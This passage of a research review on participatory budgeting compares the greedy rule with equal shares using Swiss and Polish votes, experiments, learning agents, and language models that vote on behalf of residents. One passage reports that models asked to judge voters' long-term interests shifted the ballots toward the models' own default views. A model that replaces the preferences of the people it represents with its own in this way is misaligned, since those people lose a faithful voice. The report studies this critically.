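In both towns, the second most popular project lost. In Wieliczka, 8.9% of voters supported it, and it would have taken 10% of the budget. In Świecie, 24.4% supported it, and it would have taken 36.6%. Each project therefore cost more than its supporters' share of the budget if the money were divided equally among voters.

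AGH University reports that more voters were satisfied than under the old method and that fewer had no winning project. But these figures come from ballots, and a voter counts as satisfied if a project they chose won. They improve on a recount because residents knew the rule when they voted.

The researchers who advise Polish towns also recommend a final check. After counting the votes, the town also works out the greedy result and assumes that each voter prefers whichever result funds more of their projects. If more voters prefer the greedy result, the town adopts it. This uses the improvement margin for count satisfaction as a veto. In the ten-voter example, the greedy result would win by five to four, so the town would adopt it and leave four voters with nothing. The check protects a town from a result that most voters like less, but it can also cancel the minority protection that was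 the reason for changing the rule. Piotr Faliszewski, who helped to analyse the Wieliczka vote, says that such a reversal would be very rare and is most likely in very small votes.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a variant for the Kultur Komitee, a committee of 38 residents that divided 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposals in 2025. Members had equal budgets, and groups of members responsible for particular fields had their own weighted budgets. A small committee that evaluates applications differs greatly from a town that votes, so the best evidence about voters' opinions still comes from Aarau.

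### The vote in Aarau

Aarau held its vote on how to spend 50,000 francs in June 2023, and 1,703 people took part. Each voter distributed 10 points among at least three projects. Residents had proposed 161 ideas, and 33 projects reached the ballot. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?*, give the number as 35, but 33 is almost certainly right, because the main study of the election charts results for all 33.

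*Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland* (Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues, 2024) reports that equal shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded 7 at almost the same total cost.

| | Greedy rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Winning projects | 7 | 17 |
| Average cost of a winner, in francs | 7,086 | 2,906 |
| Part of the budget spent | 99.2% | 98.8% |
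| Representation of individuals | 41% | 58% |

The best-known losing project, "Wild bees' paradise", was the third most popular, with support from 34% of voters, but it would have cost 40% of the budget. The sixth most popular, "Open Children Studio", would have cost another 18% and also lost. Five projects win under both rules, so the choice was between these two and twelve smaller ones, and each option cost about 29,000 francs. Pournaras and colleagues put the representation of voters at 75% for the twelve and 50% for the two.

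Hänggli Fricker and colleagues describe the last row of the table as the percentage of individuals represented. But if the two costly projects alone reached half the voters, the greedy result can't have reached only 41%. The figure is more likely the average share of a voter's points that went to winning projects, which is how Pournaras and colleagues define representation.

Under the new rule, five of the city's districts had more winning projects than they would have had under the greedy rule, and none had fewer.

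By the end of 2024, residents had carried out nine of the 17 winning projects, five had an extension, and three had failed, mainly because of feasibility and money. Two of those three would also have won under the greedy rule. Every calculation based on ballots still counts a voter as satisfied if the only winning project they supported was one that failed.

Aarau also gives some evidence on whether the voting rule changes what people propose, which can't be tested by recounting existing ballots. The average project on its ballot cost 14% of the budget, about half the share in 345 earlier elections under the greedy rule. Residents knew about equal shares when they made their proposals, and Pournaras and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule. This is plausible, but cities also differ in their budgets and price limits. In Zurich's 2021 vote, which used the greedy rule, the average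 project cost an even smaller share of the budget than in Aarau.

Maharjan and colleagues looked for a similar effect on topics. In recounts of the 345 elections, equal shares moved money away from public spaces, greenery and transport and towards education, culture and welfare. Public spaces and greenery lost less in the Aarau and Wieliczka votes, which might mean that residents had adapted their proposals. Wieliczka's result for greenery has a simpler explanation, since the whole programme was for environmental projects.

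### What residents of Aarau said

The researchers surveyed 3,592 people before the vote and 808 afterwards. Only 252 of the 808 had voted, and these 252 made up 15% of all voters. In the second survey, 343 people rated statements about the result from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I accept the outcome | 8.4 |
| I am satisfied with the outcome | 6.4 |
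| I was able to influence the outcome | 6.0 |
| The outcome represents the will of Aarau's citizens | 5.8 |
| The winning projects are too similar | 4.3 |
| The city should have funded fewer, more expensive projects | 3.8 |

People accepted the result much more readily than they enjoyed it. The high acceptance may not be due to equal shares. In the same study, willingness to accept the decision averaged 9.2 in 2020 and 8.5 in 2021 in Ehrendingen, a Swiss municipality where residents approve the annual budget by ordinary majority vote. Swiss residents can therefore be just as accepting of a majority vote, but because the decisions and the wording were different, the comparison doesn't show that equal shares did worse. Some of the 343 people in Aarau also hadn't voted, so they had neither won nor lost.

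The surveys also asked people to compare the two rules. Before the vote, 54% preferred equal shares and 45% thought it fairer. Afterwards, 80% preferred it and 89% thought it fairer. Pournaras and colleagues conclude that the results persuaded people, since explaining the method added only about 5 percentage points.

The change is large, but its cause is uncertain. The first survey showed people the results of a simple imaginary vote, and the second showed them the real results in Aarau under both rules. Opinions may have changed because people had experienced an election, because real projects are easier to judge, or just because 17 winners look better than 7. Those who answered the second survey may also have liked the process more than those who didn't. No group of residents voted under the greedy rule and then answered the same questions, so the surveys can't separate these explanations.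 The researchers also helped design the election they were evaluating.

Respondents were less enthusiastic when asked more specific questions. About 53% said they understood how equal shares picks the winners, and 56% understood why popular projects don't easily win, but only 41% thought this was fair. Many people evidently considered equal shares the fairer of the two rules without endorsing its most controversial effect.

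### Winners and losers

The opinions of losers are especially informative, because a voting rule has little value if people accept it only when they win. Pournaras and colleagues identified losers in three ways: by how few of their points went to winning projects, by how few went to projects that won only because of equal shares, and by whether they had supported "Wild bees' paradise".

Supporters of the bee project still preferred equal shares and considered it fairer. In general, losers favoured equal shares more strongly than winners did, and winners often preferred the greedy rule. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this. One possible reason is that few people lost everything, since every voter had to choose at least three projects and more than half the projects won. Supporters of the bee project might have reacted differently if they could have voted for it alone. There were also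 exceptions to the general pattern, with some groups moving towards the greedy rule after the vote.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict who would change their mind, and it was right in 86% of cases. People who switched to equal shares tended to be altruistic and willing to compromise. Those who switched to the greedy rule tended to be mistrustful, dissatisfied and poorly represented by the result, and to have supported the bee project. The method only shows which answers help to predict a switch, although Pournaras and colleagues describe these traits as causes. Someone might be mistrustful because their project lost, for example. The finding also doesn't show whether the election raised or lowered trust.

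Hänggli Fricker and colleagues conclude that a fair process can't fully make up for losing. They rely mainly on the 2020 budget vote in Ehrendingen, where 23 respondents had voted against the winning side. Among people who considered the process fair, losers accepted the decision significantly less than winners did. The conclusion is believable, but the evidence for it is limited, since only eight of the losers considered the process fair. The evidence also doesn't concern equal shares, because these people were reacting to a majority vote on a whole municipal budget.

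### Two results side by side

An experiment can show the same people the results of both voting rules without telling them which is which. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) did this with 180 students in Zurich in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*. The students first voted on 24 invented or adapted city projects, with an imaginary budget of 60,000 francs. They then saw two lists of winners, "A" from the greedy rule and "B" from equal shares. The lists came from the votes of 200 simulated voters, not the students' own. Half of the comparison used random votes, and half used polarised votes, in which each simulated voter favoured a particular district and topic. The two rules gave clearly different results with the polarised votes.

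The students rated both results from 1 to 5, and rated them for fairness and trustworthiness again after an explanation.

| Average rating | Greedy rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Fairness, before the explanation | 2.99 | 3.61 |
| Fairness, after the explanation | 2.97 | 3.93 |
| Trustworthiness, before the explanation | 3.07 | 3.44 |
| Trustworthiness, after the explanation | 3.31 | 3.88 |

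Equal shares did better than the greedy rule on every question, even though it was harder to understand. Among the students who read a description of how both rules work, 87% said they understood the greedy rule well, compared with 49% for equal shares. Its complexity therefore didn't prevent trust, at least among university students.

The satisfaction ratings don't refute the recounts, in which the greedy rule usually has the higher average cost satisfaction, although the two seem to conflict. The greedy rule had chosen projects that were popular with the 200 simulated voters, and there was no reason for these to be the students' favourites. The students may also have been expressing approval of the whole list, since the tables showed each project's district and topic, which made it easy to see which list was more balanced. The ratings therefore measure something broader than the amount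 of money spent on a person's choices.

Hänggli Fricker and colleagues analysed the same experiment and found that a student's winnings predicted satisfaction about twice as strongly under the greedy rule as under equal shares. Yang and colleagues found that students considered the greedy result fairer if it included more of the projects they had chosen, but found no significant link for equal shares. Students therefore seem to have been less self-interested when they rated the fairness of equal shares. However, their final choice between the rules, which affected their pay, depended more on satisfaction than on fairness. Differences in trust and understanding had no significant effect on that choice.

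*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Hausladen and colleagues, *How voting rules impact legitimacy*, as confirming that people see the results of the fairer voting methods as more legitimate, particularly when opinion is polarised.

### What the Zurich ballots reveal about welfare

In the first part of the Zurich experiment, expensive projects did not consistently get more votes, even though the students had a small cash incentive to choose them. Every project cost either 5,000 or 10,000 francs, and the students earned up to 20 francs depending on how much money went to the projects they had chosen. Asked what had influenced them, they rated a project's topic at 4.1 out of 5, its location at 3.3 and its cost at 2.0. Cost satisfaction, a measure of a voter's welfare, assumes that a supporter gains twice as much from a project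 that costs twice as much. If that were true, the expensive projects should have been more popular.

Students also voted with six types of ballot and said which they would recommend to a city. They most liked ranking five projects or dividing 10 points among five projects. They least liked approving any number of projects, even though they found it the easiest. Their main complaint was that it didn't let them show their priorities. How well a ballot expressed their preferences strongly predicted whether they recommended it, while how easy it was made almost no difference.

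This is awkward for measures of welfare that treat all approvals as equal. However, the type of ballot affected which projects won less than the voting rule did. Switching ballot types changed the outcome for an average of 1.7 projects under the greedy rule and 1.1 under equal shares.

### Choosing for other people

Someone who chooses for others can ignore their own interests, and a researcher can tell them exactly how much each person would gain. Rosenfeld and Talmon ran such an experiment with 60 Israeli and 40 Polish students. Each student played the manager of a shopping mall with five stores and a grant of 10 million shekels for improvements. A table showed each project's cost and the revenue it would bring to each store. The instructions included an example, with amounts in millions of shekels, in which the measures disagree.

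| Projects funded | Gains of stores A to E | Total | Lowest | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 11, 10, 12, 6, 15 | 54 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 | 46 | 8 | 0.05 |

The first set has the highest possible total and the second has the highest possible minimum. The manager would have to give up 8 million of the mall's total gain to give store D another 2 million.

In each of five such problems, students chose between five sets of projects. One set maximised the stores' total gain, another maximised the smallest gain, and a third maximised the Nash product, which is the stores' gains multiplied together. The product rises by half when one store's gain goes from 2 to 3, but by only a tenth when it goes from 10 to 11, so it favours the worse-off without ignoring everyone else. The other two sets came from rules designed for proportionality.

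| Students chose the set with | Israel | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| the highest product | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| the highest total | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| the highest minimum | 20.5% | 17.4% |
| a result from either proportional rule | 11.7% | 11.9% |

The product was the most common choice in both countries, although its lead over the total was not clearly significant. As a test of voting rules, it has the same weakness as egalitarian welfare. A single voter with nothing makes the product 0, so in a large election almost every result would tie.

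When the students ranked three aims in words, their answers differed from their choices. They put the highest total for the mall clearly first, ahead of balancing the stores' gains and not neglecting any store. Only about a fifth ranked the aims in nearly the same order as their choices implied. The researchers suspect that the wording they used was partly responsible. Either way, a survey that asks people only for their principles may not predict which results they would choose.

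The proportional rules' low score doesn't contradict the Zurich ratings. Equal shares wasn't one of the options, and with five stores there are hardly any groups to represent. To run the proportional rules, the researchers also had to reduce each store's revenue figures to a list of its three best projects, which threw away much of the information the students could see.

In the second experiment, students chose projects for an apartment building using only the residents' approvals. Those who had picked between sets with the highest total satisfaction then ranked five criteria. Their two favourites were that every voter should get at least one approved project (average rank 1.5) and that the most approved projects should win (1.65). The first requires an exclusion ratio of 0, and the second is the idea behind the greedy rule. The students apparently wanted both, but in many elections a city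 can't satisfy the two together.

Participants had nothing at stake in these choices beyond the chance of a gift card in a raffle. Most were students of computing and related subjects, who may be unusually comfortable with tables of numbers. Such a task can show which results people find reasonable when they know all the gains, but not how they would react if a playground they wanted lost the vote.

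### A high average above a guaranteed floor

*Choosing Justice* (1992), by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, describes experiments that tested a way to combine utilitarian and egalitarian aims. Groups of five students discussed how to divide income in an imaginary society. They could choose the highest average income, the highest minimum income, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, or the highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. Each group had to agree unanimously before its members knew their own incomes. The experimenters then assigned incomes at random and paid the students accordingly.

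Nearly four in five groups chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum. About one in eight chose to maximize the average without a guaranteed minimum, which is Harsanyi's principle, and almost none chose to maximize the minimum, which is the maximin principle associated with Rawls. The set-up resembles the thought experiments of Harsanyi and Rawls.

For a vote on projects, the principle would be to choose the affordable set W that solves

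$$\max_W \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(W) \ge f \ \text{ for every voter } i$$

where f is the floor. In the ten-voter example, with cost satisfaction as the measure of welfare, a floor of 0 leads to the greedy result. Any floor above 0 and up to 10 leads to A, C and D, the only affordable set that gives everyone something. No set can meet a floor above 10, because voter 10 approved only a project that costs 10. For the three villages, any floor above 0 and up to $6 million selects the schools that Sreedurga and colleagues suggest. The same set has the highest Nash product.

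The principle doesn't specify how high the floor should be. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had to agree on an amount of money, and a city would have to decide something similar. People's views on income also may not apply to public projects. A floor under incomes protects people from poverty, but a resident whose projects all lose can still use the city's other parks and schools. People may therefore accept a smaller loss in average welfare in exchange for a floor in a budget vote.

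The groups' unanimity is better evidence that a principle is fair than a majority's preference, because nobody could tailor the principle to their own position. But it isn't proof, because a group can also agree on a principle out of caution or because it is an easy compromise.

The most practical difficulty is that an experimenter can divide money into any amounts, but a city must fund whole projects. In most larger elections, both rules leave some voter with nothing, and a strict floor would often be impossible to meet. A city could instead limit the exclusion ratio, so that at most, say, 10% of voters are left without a funded project, and choose the result with the highest average satisfaction within that limit. In Warsaw's citywide recounts, equal shares would typically meet this limit but the greedy rule would not. If the limit were 20%, both would meet it, and the city would choose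 the greedy rule's result because its average satisfaction is higher.

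## Simulated voters trained or prompted to cast ballots

Simulated voters can cast new ballots under any rule, as often as a researcher likes, whereas a recount keeps the ballots fixed and an experiment can ask people about only a few results. Some researchers train computer agents to adapt their ballots to the rule. Others prompt a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to vote as a particular resident would.

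### One learning agent for each voter

In *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting*, Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras simulated Aarau's 2023 vote, with 1,703 voters and 33 projects, and Toulouse's 2019 vote, with 1,494 voters and 30 projects. They gave each voter an agent, a neural network that learns by trial and error. In every round, the agents cast ballots, the voting rule picked the winners, and each agent received a reward that depended on its ballot and the winners. The agents then adjusted their networks to favour ballots that had brought higher rewards. The researchers trained the agents for 400 rounds and repeated the experiment ten times.

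An Aarau voter distributes 10 points among 33 projects, which allows about 1.5 billion different ballots, too many for an agent to compare. The researchers therefore split the decision into ten smaller ones, each assigning one point to one project. They also dropped Aarau's requirement that voters support at least three projects.

The reward depends on topics. The researchers sorted projects into nine topics, such as culture, sport and public transport, and assumed that a voter favours every topic of every project the real voter had supported. They call this assumption crude, since someone may support a project in spite of one of its topics. Write Tᵢ for the topics voter i favours, Sₚ for the topics of project p, and xᵢ(p) for the points the agent gives it. In Aarau the reward is

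$$R_i = \sum_{p \in W} \log c(p) \cdot \frac{|T_i \cap S_p|}{|T_i|} \cdot \frac{|T_i \cap S_p|}{|S_p|} \cdot \frac{x_i(p)}{10}$$

Suppose a winning project costs 5,000 francs and has two topics. The voter favours four topics, including both of the project's, and the agent gave the project 3 of its 10 points. The fractions are then 2/4, 2/2 and 3/10, and their product is 0.15. Multiplying this by the natural logarithm of 5,000, about 8.5, gives a reward of about 1.3. A winning project earns the agent nothing if it has no topic the voter favours or if the agent gave it no points.

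The next table shows cost satisfaction, defined here as the percentage of the money spent on winning projects that went to projects on the voter's ballot. The figures for real voters come from applying both rules to the ballots people cast.

| | Real voters, greedy | Real voters, equal shares | Agents, greedy | Agents, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau, average | 29.4% | 20.3% | 37.9% | 29.5% |
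| Aarau, lowest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Aarau, Gini | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Toulouse, average | 21.6% | 11.9% | 27.8% | 21.2% |
| Toulouse, lowest | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Toulouse, Gini | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

After training, average satisfaction rose and the Gini coefficient fell in both cities and under both rules. The lowest satisfaction rose above zero in every case except Aarau under the greedy rule. The agents gave more of their points to cheaper projects than the real voters had. The researchers conclude that voters could reach a fairer and more satisfying result by compromising on cost.

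### What the agents' satisfaction measures

A problem with this conclusion is that the study scores both real voters and agents against the ballots they themselves cast. An agent can therefore raise its satisfaction by voting for projects that were going to win anyway.

In the ten-voter example, suppose voters 7 to 10 learn that C and D always lose under the greedy rule, so they approve A instead. The rule still funds A and B, and these voters still want C and D, but all three measures improve when calculated from the new ballots. Total cost satisfaction rises from 560 to 800, the minimum rises from 0 to 60, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.44 to 0.13.

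Agents are rewarded for a winning project only if it shares a topic with the voter's favourites, but this restriction is loose. Each real voter in Aarau supported at least three projects, each with one or more of only nine topics, so many winners would match at least one. The reward also doesn't depend on a project's location, so a resident who wanted a playground nearby counts as equally well served by one across town with the same topics and price. Scoring the agents' winners against the real voters' ballots would be a better test of whether the new result serves people better.

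The comparison between the two rules is more convincing than the comparison between agents and people, because the agents' satisfaction has the same bias under both rules. In both cities, equal shares gives the agents a lower Gini coefficient, and the greedy rule gives them higher average satisfaction. Real ballots show the same pattern, so letting the ballots adapt to the rule did not reverse it. But the published table gives no spread across the ten repetitions, so small differences, such as the one between minimums of 0.6% and 1.2%, may be due to chance.

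On the real ballots in Aarau, average cost satisfaction multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient is 16.8% for the greedy rule and 12.8% for equal shares. In Toulouse, the figures are 9.9% and 6.8%. Equal shares distributes cost satisfaction more equally in both cities, but not by enough to offset its lower average in this measure.

### Percentages of different numbers of winners

The study also reports project satisfaction, the percentage of winning projects that a voter supported. Real Aarau voters average 27.8% under the greedy rule and 16.9% under equal shares. But the greedy rule selects 7 projects and equal shares selects 17, so the average voter supported more winners under equal shares (about 2.9) than under the greedy rule (about 1.9), despite the lower percentage.

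Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, find seven or eight greedy winners, depending on the calculation. Even with eight, the average would be only 2.2.

The Gini coefficient is 0.33 under both rules, and dividing by the number of winners doesn't change it. Equal shares is therefore better in Aarau when measured by the number of funded projects per voter, with a higher average and the same relative inequality. The greedy rule has the higher average cost satisfaction, and these percentages are a fair comparison because both rules spend almost the whole budget.

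The agents' project satisfaction suggests that after 400 rounds they had not found the best strategy under their reward formula. The lowest score in Aarau under equal shares is 5.26%, or 1/19, so the rule probably funded 19 projects, one of which the worst-off agent had supported. The average of 31.1% would then mean that each agent supported about six winners. But an agent's own ballot hardly affects the result among 1,703 voters, so for any given set of winners, the agent gets the highest reward by putting all ten points on the one that suits it best. If the agents learned to do this with more training, their rewards would rise while their project satisfaction fell to 1/19.

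### An average share above the budget

The study's third measure of welfare is the share. Voters' shares add up to no more than the money spent, so the average share can't exceed the budget per voter, which is 29.4 francs in Aarau and €669 in Toulouse.

| Average share | Ceiling | Real voters, greedy | Real voters, equal shares | Agents, greedy | Agents, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau, francs | 29.4 | 29.1 | 28.8 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
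| Toulouse, euros | 669 | 669 | 667 | 567 | 502 |

The real elections are just below this ceiling only because both rules spent nearly all the money. The lower figures for agents mean that the city either left money unspent or spent it on projects no agent supported. In Toulouse under equal shares, a quarter of the budget was either unspent or spent on such projects.

The figure of 31.2 francs can't be right, because with 1,703 voters it would mean spending about 53,100 francs from a budget of 50,000. Either the winners cost more than the budget, or the calculation departed from the paper's formula. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the other share figures for these agents, a minimum of 4.22 francs and a Gini coefficient of 0.15, are doubtful too.

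### Why the agents chose cheaper projects

The reward formula encourages the shift to cheaper projects, though the shift is also plausible because recounts show that funding many small projects leaves fewer voters with nothing. The formula uses the logarithm of the cost, so a project for 10,000 francs earns only 8% more than an equally well-matched one for 5,000. If satisfaction rose in proportion to cost, the expensive project would be worth twice as much. The agents therefore gave up very little by choosing cheap projects, and funding more projects makes it more likely that each agent finds a good match among the winners.

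Some of the shift towards cheaper projects may also be left over from the start of training, when agents vote more or less at random. Random ballots give about half the points to the cheaper half of the projects. Real voters preferred the more expensive half, so even an agent that had learned nothing would appear to have shifted towards cheaper projects.

A simulation with a different reward, such as one proportional to cost, would show how much the advice depends on the reward formula. For now, the study is better evidence of how ballots might adapt to a voting rule than of what residents should give up.

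### Language models in place of absent voters

A researcher can simulate a voter without a reward formula by describing a resident in words, listing the projects and asking a language model for a ballot. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, did this for Aarau and for the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama3-8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, prompting them between June and November 2023 and between April and August 2025. For Aarau's real vote, the descriptions came from 505 voters who had answered a survey about themselves, their politics and the types of project they liked.

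The researchers compared ballots by pairs of projects. For each pair in which a resident preferred one project, they counted a match if the model's ballot showed the same preference. In the two-candidate US elections, the models correctly predicted the choices of 84.5% of voters. Individual ballots matched on 28% of pairs in a hypothetical vote on five projects from the Aarau survey, and on only 5.7% in the real vote on 33 projects. Choosing four of the 33 projects at random would match about 11% of the pairs in which a resident approved one project but not the other, so the models apparently predicted a particular resident's choices no better than random guessing.

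The winners produced by the models' ballots were much closer to the real winners than the ballots themselves were to the real ballots. Under equal shares and Phragmén's sequential rule, the winners matched on 69.9% of pairs on average, which was 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair voting rules are resilient to the models' errors.

Part of the difference comes from the number of winners. If a rule picks 17 of 33 projects at random, the result matches another set of 17 on about 26% of pairs. With seven winners, the figure is 17%. To adjust for this, the researchers kept only the most popular winners under equal shares, matching the number chosen by the greedy rule. This reduced the advantage from 31.6% to 22.8%.

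A further reason is that cheap projects need few supporters to win under equal shares, so they tend to win whoever votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same when the researchers removed 80% of the voters. Equal shares will also pick similar winners when a language model fills in the ballots. This is useful when turnout is low, but it doesn't show that the models predicted voters' preferences accurately. Resilience to bad ballots also doesn't make a rule fair, since a rule that always funded the same projects would be just as resilient.

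### When an error moves the money

The effect of a wrong ballot also depends on how divided the voters are. Suppose a hundred people vote on many small projects. Fifty-five want parks and 45 want cycle lanes, and there are enough projects of either kind to use up the budget. If the models that vote for them wrongly cast ten park supporters' ballots for cycle lanes, the count becomes 45 for parks and 55 for cycle lanes. The greedy rule then moves the whole budget from parks to cycle lanes, while equal shares moves about a tenth of it.

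If the real split were 80 to 20, the same ten errors would make it 70 to 30. The greedy rule would still give everything to parks, while equal shares would again move a tenth of the money. Equal shares therefore avoids sudden reversals, but the greedy rule can be more stable when one side has a large majority. Which rule appears more resilient depends on the kind of electorate the researcher tests.

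Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether models could make up for low turnout. They removed residents who seemed likely to abstain because of low interest in politics, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions, and replaced some of them with models. This restored some of the lost winners. The proportional rules recovered on average 7.5% more of the lost agreement than the greedy rule, or 6.7% more with equal numbers of winners, a much smaller advantage than for whole electorates. The researchers knew what these "abstainers" wanted because all of them had in fact voted. Real abstainers may differ from them, and are less likely to have filled in the survey that the models rely on.

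Li and Pournaras instead simulated other people as stand-ins. In their model of Aarau, the half of the survey respondents with the least expertise delegate their votes to more expert residents. If those experts vote according to their own preferences, agreement with the full-turnout result is 3% lower under equal shares than if the others had abstained, and 10% lower under the greedy rule. A free clothes exchange and a boule project lose in at least 90% of the equal-shares runs, because the experts tend to be older and give these projects few points. If each expert instead casts the average ballot of everyone they represent, agreement rises by 7% and both projects win every time.

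Equal shares again changes less than the greedy rule, but whether particular projects win still depends on the quality of the representation. Li and Pournaras point out that this problem could be worse with language models, because many voters may rely on the same model, and one bias then affects all their votes.

### Errors that disappear from totals

Predicting a population's preferences well is easier than predicting each person's. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-3 8B, on Brazilians' choices between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. The models predicted individual choices better than assuming that everyone supports every policy of the candidate on their political side. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of real answers gave a better estimate of the population's preferences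 than the sample alone.

Accurate vote totals may be enough to measure utilitarian welfare. Total count satisfaction is the number of votes for the funded projects, so it stays right if the models' errors cancel out within each project. Egalitarian welfare and the Gini coefficient also depend on which votes belong to the same person, so simulated ballots can give every project the right number of votes and still get both measures wrong. Suppose ten people vote and each of two funded projects has five supporters, for a total of 10 votes. If nobody supports both projects, everyone gets one project they voted for, so the minimum is 1 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If the same five people support both, the minimum is 0 and the coefficient is 0.5.

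In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) found errors that cancel out in this way. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B vote on behalf of respondents to surveys about the same three US elections. In 2020, Claude's votes matched those of 85% of voters, and its overall Democratic share was off by only 3.1 percentage points. But it made men's Democratic share 10.6 points too low and women's 3.5 points too high. Over the three elections, the simulated gap between men and women was about three times the real one.

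Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community increased the error for some groups. For Native American voters in 2020, the error rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although this group had only 89 people. Leaving gender out of the description reduced the largest error between men and women by 42%, but leaving out race increased the average error between racial groups by about as much.

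These elections had only two options, so they don't test equal shares directly. But a consistent error about a group could also matter under a proportional rule. If models made similar mistakes about which projects men prefer, the rule could give men their proportional share of the money but spend it on the wrong projects.

Better models may not solve this. The small Llama model was right slightly more often than Claude for 2020, which suggests that accuracy is limited by what a short description reveals about a person. The results for projects are more likely to be out of date, since most of the models they used are several years old and much weaker than those of late 2026.

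### Models that vote too much alike

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B vote on the same 24 Zurich projects that 180 students had voted on. The order of the projects affected the models' choices, and the models' collective results were less diverse than the students'. Describing a different person in each prompt reduced some of these biases. Increasing the randomness of a model's answers made its ballots more varied but less accurate.

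Simulated ballots that vary too little make the results look fairer than they are. If a model casts the same ballot for everyone, all voters have the same utility whichever projects win. The lowest utility then equals the average, and the Gini coefficient is 0 as long as the city funds at least one project on that ballot. Equal shares also loses its advantage over the greedy rule, because there is no minority to protect. Low inequality among simulated voters may therefore only mean that the simulation leaves out the disagreements that make a fair rule necessary.

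Asking a model to judge what is good for a voter increases this danger. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku a hundred invented American voters. In one condition, the models predicted how each person would vote. In another, they estimated how each policy would affect the person over time and voted for the better option. On policies that experts disagree about, the second method with a long-term view raised agreement with the model's own default answers from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration across the models rose from 59% to 92%. The voters' descriptions were the same in both conditions, so the disagreement among them shrank because of the instructions.

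*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) used GPT-4o agents to vote on transport policies, each on behalf of one of 77 communities in Chicago. Three voting methods produced similar results, and the egalitarian policy missed the top five even when the agents could approve as many policies as they liked. The paper interprets this as a sign that the agents' combined preferences are closer to utilitarian than egalitarian values. But a community that is already well served has little reason to vote for the policy that most helps the worst-off, so the low vote may reflect the majority's interests rather than any view about what is fair.
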